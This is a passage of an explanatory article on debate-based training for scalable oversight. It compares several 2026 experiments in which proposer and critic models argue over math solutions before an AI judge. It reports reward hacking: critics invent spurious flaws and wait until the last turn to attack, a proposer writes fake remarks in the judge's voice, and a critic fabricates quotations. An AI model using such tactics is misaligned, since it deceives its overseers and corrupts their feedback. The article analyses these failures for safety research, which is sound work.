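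Refutation had little to do with the result. Judges were right 77 percent of the time after a debate and 75 percent of the time after reading two consultants who had never seen each other's speeches. Judges were also as accurate after one-round debates, in which neither debater could reply, as after two-round debates. The trained debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story, which probably helped the judge more than its rebuttals did.

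Because both experiments assigned the answers, they couldn't show whether a model that chooses its own answer learns to choose the truth.

### A critic that gains only from rejection

An experiment from July 2026 let the debater choose. One copy of a model, the proposer, solves a mathematics problem, and another copy, the critic, comments on the solution. The longer version has four turns:

1. The proposer gives a solution.
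2. The critic responds to it.
3. The proposer replies.
4. The critic makes a final statement, and the judge decides whether the solution is correct.

The shorter version ends after the second turn. In both versions, the proposer gains if the judge accepts the solution, and the critic gains if the judge rejects it. The critic earns nothing for acknowledging that a correct solution is correct.

The problems came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a collection of competition questions. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model, played both proposer and critic, writing at most 768 tokens (several hundred words) at a time. The judge was either the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B or another copy of Qwen. Each training step used 512 debates, eight on each of 64 problems, and 100 steps of the longer version cost about $250. For comparison, the team trained a proposer with no critic, a setup they called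 consultancy, and a proposer whose reward depended on the true answers.

Proposals became more accurate in every run. With the weak judge, training on the true answers did best, consultancy did worst, and the two debate versions fell in between. With the stronger judge, the four runs were hard to tell apart because that judge could classify solutions almost perfectly before training started.

In the longer debates with the weak judge, agreement between the verdicts and the truth fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The same thing happened with the stronger judge, but more slowly and less severely.

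Transcripts showed that this happened because the critic had learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotional language, repeatedly calling sound work incomplete or short of a proof. The team calls these attacks spurious critiques. In the four-turn version, the critic also learned to say at first that the solution appeared correct, then declare it wrong in the fourth and final turn. The proposer therefore had nothing to rebut in the third turn and could not reply after the fourth.

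The team blames two features of the rules: the critic is always rewarded when a solution is rejected, and it always speaks last. The first problem gets worse as proposals improve. If 90 percent of solutions are correct, then in nine out of ten debates the critic can earn a reward only by making a false accusation.

These were single runs with one random seed, and the team had worked harder on the debate prompts than on the consultancy prompts. The team also prompted debaters to seek the truth, and nobody tested what happened without that instruction. Qwen could already solve most of these problems, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* suggests that the July team had to weaken it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from Qwen learning to fit what it already knew into a short answer.

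### How proposals can improve while verdicts get worse

Suppose, using invented figures, that after seeing many spurious critiques the judge accepts only 20 percent of correct solutions and 5 percent of wrong ones. The proposer will usually lose even when it is right, but being right still makes it four times as likely to win. If the share of its solutions that are correct rises from 60 to 90 percent, its win rate rises from 14 to 18.5 percent.

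For a single proposal, then, the important number is the acceptance gap, which is how much more often the judge accepts correct solutions than wrong ones. The condition that honesty must win more than 50 percent of the time applies to debates between two answers, where an honest debater can switch to the dishonest side and get that side's chance of winning. A proposer can't switch places with the critic, so it can only choose between a correct solution and a wrong one, and the critic will attack either.

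The table assumes that 70 percent of the solutions are correct.

| Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Acceptance gap | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | +80 points | 90% |
| 20% | 5% | +15 points | 42.5% |
| 0% | 0% | 0 | 30% |
| 90% | 95% | −5 points | 64.5% |

The judge in the second row is right less than half the time, yet training still favours correct solutions. The last row's judge trains the proposer to give wrong solutions, despite being right almost two-thirds of the time. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that published its own debate study the same month, says more generally that the proposer can become more accurate even if the judge does not, as long as the judge's signal is informative on average.

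Judge accuracy can fall because the proposer has improved. If the judge accepts 20 percent of correct solutions and 5 percent of incorrect ones, it is right about half the time when 60 percent of solutions are correct, but only 27.5 percent of the time when 90 percent are. This can't fully explain the drop in the July runs, because the judge's rejection rate for correct solutions also rose.

A small gap also slows learning. The July team scored each solution against the average for eight attempts at the same problem, so the proposer learns nothing when all eight get the same verdict. Suppose four of the eight are correct and the judge gives a plain yes or no. If the judge accepts 20 percent of correct solutions and 5 percent of incorrect ones, it rejects all eight about a third of the time. With rates of 90 and 10 percent, all eight almost never get the same verdict.

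The gap has to exist among attempts at the same problem. If the judge accepts most solutions to easy problems and few solutions to hard ones, correct solutions will have a higher acceptance rate overall even if the judge can't tell right from wrong on any one problem. As with win rates, the gap also has to hold for the wrong solutions a trained proposer would write, not just on average.

### Why debaters who choose freely often agree

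The July team used a single proposal because two debaters who could each choose a solution often gave essentially the same one. They then either agreed or argued about superficial details. Elasky and colleagues also gave up on debates with two proposers, because if the judge looks only at the quality of each final answer, neither debater has any incentive to engage with the other.

Suppose each debater is right 80 percent of the time, independently of the other, and the judge picks a correct answer over a wrong one 80 percent of the time. Out of 100 debates, 64 have two correct answers, four have two wrong ones, and 32 have one of each. The judge endorses a correct answer in 89.6 percent of debates, but a coin flip would do so in 80 percent.

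Debaters who agree still have an incentive to be right, because a correct answer raises a debater's chance of winning whatever the opponent answers. But in the 68 debates where both are right or both are wrong, something besides correctness decides the winner, and training reinforces it. If the debaters improve until each is right 95 percent of the time, both will be right or both wrong in more than 90 debates out of 100. Two copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, which leaves even fewer debates where only one side is right.

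A critic who must object guarantees a disagreement in every debate, but when the proposal is correct, the disagreement is fake.

### Repairs to the rules

The July team suggests a large penalty for the critic whenever the proposer can identify a critique as spurious. Demski's loss of two points for a refuted statement has the same purpose. The less often the proposer succeeds, the larger the penalty has to be. Suppose a false attack gets a correct solution rejected 80 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent if the critic admits the solution is fine. If the proposer exposes one false attack in four, the penalty has to be more than 0.7/0.25, or 2.8, times the reward for a rejection.

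Someone also has to decide which critiques are spurious. If the judge who was just fooled by a spurious critique makes that decision, the proposer may seldom convince the judge that it was spurious, and will learn to call valid critiques spurious too. If the judge wrongly agrees one time in ten, a critic who was right loses an average of 0.28 from a penalty of 2.8.

They also suggest that both sides make their final statements simultaneously. The critic could still change its position at the end, but the proposer would be speaking then too. However, the proposer would have to guess what the critic was going to say, and simultaneous statements would not reduce the reward for false accusations.

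*Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a reply by a former competitive debater, contrasts the critic's last-minute attack with American policy debate, where the closing speeches are for rebuttal and judges normally disregard new arguments in them. A similar rule would cover the critic who agrees first and attacks later, but it would be harder to apply to one who hints at a flaw early and explains it only at the end. A weak judge might not notice either tactic.

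The July team doesn't know whether such patches would add up to a robust set of rules or whether subtler failures would keep appearing.

### A critic with a word limit

Google DeepMind's result, from August 2026, looks much better for debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Alice solves a competition mathematics problem and Bob criticises her solution. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class learns both roles, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is the judge and isn't trained. The judge gives eight separate verdicts on each debate. Alice's reward is the fraction of verdicts in her favour, and Bob's is the remaining fraction.

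The main difference from the July rules is that Bob has at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.

| Training | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Alice and the judge, no Bob | 72.6% |
| Alice, Bob and the judge | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Adding Bob closed about 45 percent of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on the true answers. Without Bob, Alice's accuracy peaked and then fell while her reward kept rising. This is reward hacking, which means gaining reward without giving better answers. She learned to include remarks in the voice of the judge or of an approving Bob, and about 90 percent of her solutions had them by the time training was 30 percent complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With Bob, her accuracy stayed near its peak. That matters more than the two extra points suggest, because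 on questions without known answers, nobody could tell when to stop training.

The team measured how well the judge's verdicts matched the true answers using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which ranges from −1 to 1. It is positive exactly when the acceptance gap is positive. The coefficient fell steadily without Bob and held up much longer with him.

In most runs, Bob was prompted to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often conceded. By the end he rarely did, and he behaved just like a Bob prompted to make the strongest case against Alice. This scoring counts conceding as a full loss, so Bob has no reason to concede, regardless of his prompt. Preliminary runs that allowed draws did no better than training without Bob.

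The 150-word limit on Bob's critiques was essential. Without it, his critiques grew longer until he won on almost every problem, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. The acceptance gap probably explains the collapse, because when Bob wins nearly every time, Alice gets nearly the same reward whether she is right or wrong. In July the critic could write several times as much as DeepMind's Bob, but it apparently never became that dominant, so the proposer kept improving. The limit's drawback is that some errors take more than 150 words to explain.

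Even with the limit, Bob quibbled over the wording of problems and, in some runs, used bold type and capital letters. In their summary, the researchers say this looks like hacking the judge, but they accept some dishonesty from Bob. They keep only Alice's first answer when the system is in use, and they compare Bob to a defence attorney who has to argue the case whatever the facts are. The comparison is less reassuring because Alice and Bob share the same weights, so the model that answers users has also practised making false accusations. The team has left the effect of debate training on deception to future work.

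### When Alice has the last word

DeepMind also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. Bob then bluffed constantly, inventing quotations from Alice's solution or claiming that she had misread the problem, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply made the weakened judge's verdicts more reliable and raised her accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge and no reply. A reply made no difference with the normal judge.

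This fits the July team's view that the critic benefits from speaking last. But a reply also gives the judge more information, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Alice used her reply to answer Bob in capitals.

In another test, Alice was prompted to give a wrong answer and hide the mistake. With training, she eventually ignored the instruction and solved the problems, reaching about the same peak accuracy as usual, presumably because correct solutions were an easier way to win. This also happened without Bob, so debate can't fully explain the result. An instruction to deceive is also easier to overcome than a habit of deception that a model has acquired in training.

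Bob learned to classify Alice's solutions well when the researchers rewarded him for classifying them correctly, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the right verdict. He could tell whether a solution was correct but had trouble convincing the judge. Rules that reward an honest critic would not solve that problem by themselves.

The evidence for the improvement in peak accuracy comes from four runs with Bob and three without. The team puts the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.9 percent, but says this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. To keep training stable with two players, the team also cut the learning rate by three quarters, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. This matters for the main result because slower training could explain some of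 the delay in reward hacking. The three runs without Bob differed only in their random seeds, so they don't rule this out. A run without Bob at the lower learning rate would help to settle it.

### Does the critic have to learn?

The study by Arcadia Alignment suggests that the critic may not need training. The study used selection to imitate training. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. These came to about 52,500 texts and cost roughly $500. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, then estimated the chance that each solution was correct, given the debate about it.

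The researchers simulate a better critic by taking samples of ten critiques and favouring the one in each that hurts the solution most. They simulate a better proposer by favouring the solution that does best against those critiques. This lets them strengthen one side without changing the other, which is otherwise difficult when both share one set of weights.

The 28 questions came from three sources: programming problems, formal proofs, and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. Selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised accuracy by about 20 points on the puzzles but lowered it on the programming problems, even as the judge rated the solutions more favourably. Adding an ordinary critic reversed that decline. Selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no further difference on any of the three. Adding a rebuttal helped on the programming problems and the puzzles but hurt on the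 proofs, and selecting better rebuttals had no clear further benefit.

A harsher critic does not necessarily widen the gap between how often the judge accepts correct solutions and how often it accepts wrong ones. If the critic lowers acceptance of correct solutions from 70 to 40 percent and of wrong ones from 40 to 10 percent, the gap is still 30 points, and the proposer gains as much from being right as before. Arcadia's prompts also forbade the critic to concede, so there were no honest "this is correct" responses to select.

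In one of the published examples, the winning critique is partly false. The problem is to find how many steps a random walk needs on average to visit every point of a star with N arms of length M. The proposed formula is N × M × (N × M + N − 1). According to the stronger critique, the right answer for two arms of length one is 4, while the formula gives 6. This critique lowers the judge's estimate that the solution is correct from 59 percent to zero. The formula is wrong, but the right answer is 5, not 4. The first step reaches one arm, and each later attempt to reach the other takes two steps and succeeds half the time, so the average is 1 + 2 × 2.

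In a follow-up, one of the researchers averaged the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques instead of picking the harshest one. Averaging helped a lot, while picking the harshest critique helped very little except on programming problems with rebuttals. Much of the critic's value may therefore come from having a noisy judge score the same solution several times.

DeepMind reached nearly the opposite conclusion about training the critic. In its preliminary runs, a fixed critic did no better than no critic, and the team concluded that Bob has to learn alongside Alice. The two results may be compatible, because Arcadia selected solutions separately for each question and so couldn't detect a trick that a proposer learns on one question and uses on all the others. Alice's imitation of the judge was such a trick. DeepMind also found that rewards from an AI judge carried over to new problems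 better than rewards for true answers did, perhaps because a judge's weaknesses are similar across problems. A fixed critic has weaknesses too, and a proposer that trains against it for long enough may find them.

Arcadia's null result is also imprecise, because its samples were too small to detect a modest benefit from a stronger critic. On five of the ten programming problems, stronger critiques did help, mostly by finding inputs on which a wrong solution failed. The debaters could not reason privately, so critics often announced several flaws and withdrew them before reaching a real one, which made the judge suspicious. The researchers suggest that training the critic might start to help only once the proposer has learned to exploit an untrained critic.

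A long training run with a fixed critic still needs to be compared with one that uses a learning critic, with the same models, problems and word limits. The July team lists a fixed critic among the comparisons it most wants to add. If the fixed critic did as well, developers could drop the reward for rejection, which would remove the incentive to invent flaws.
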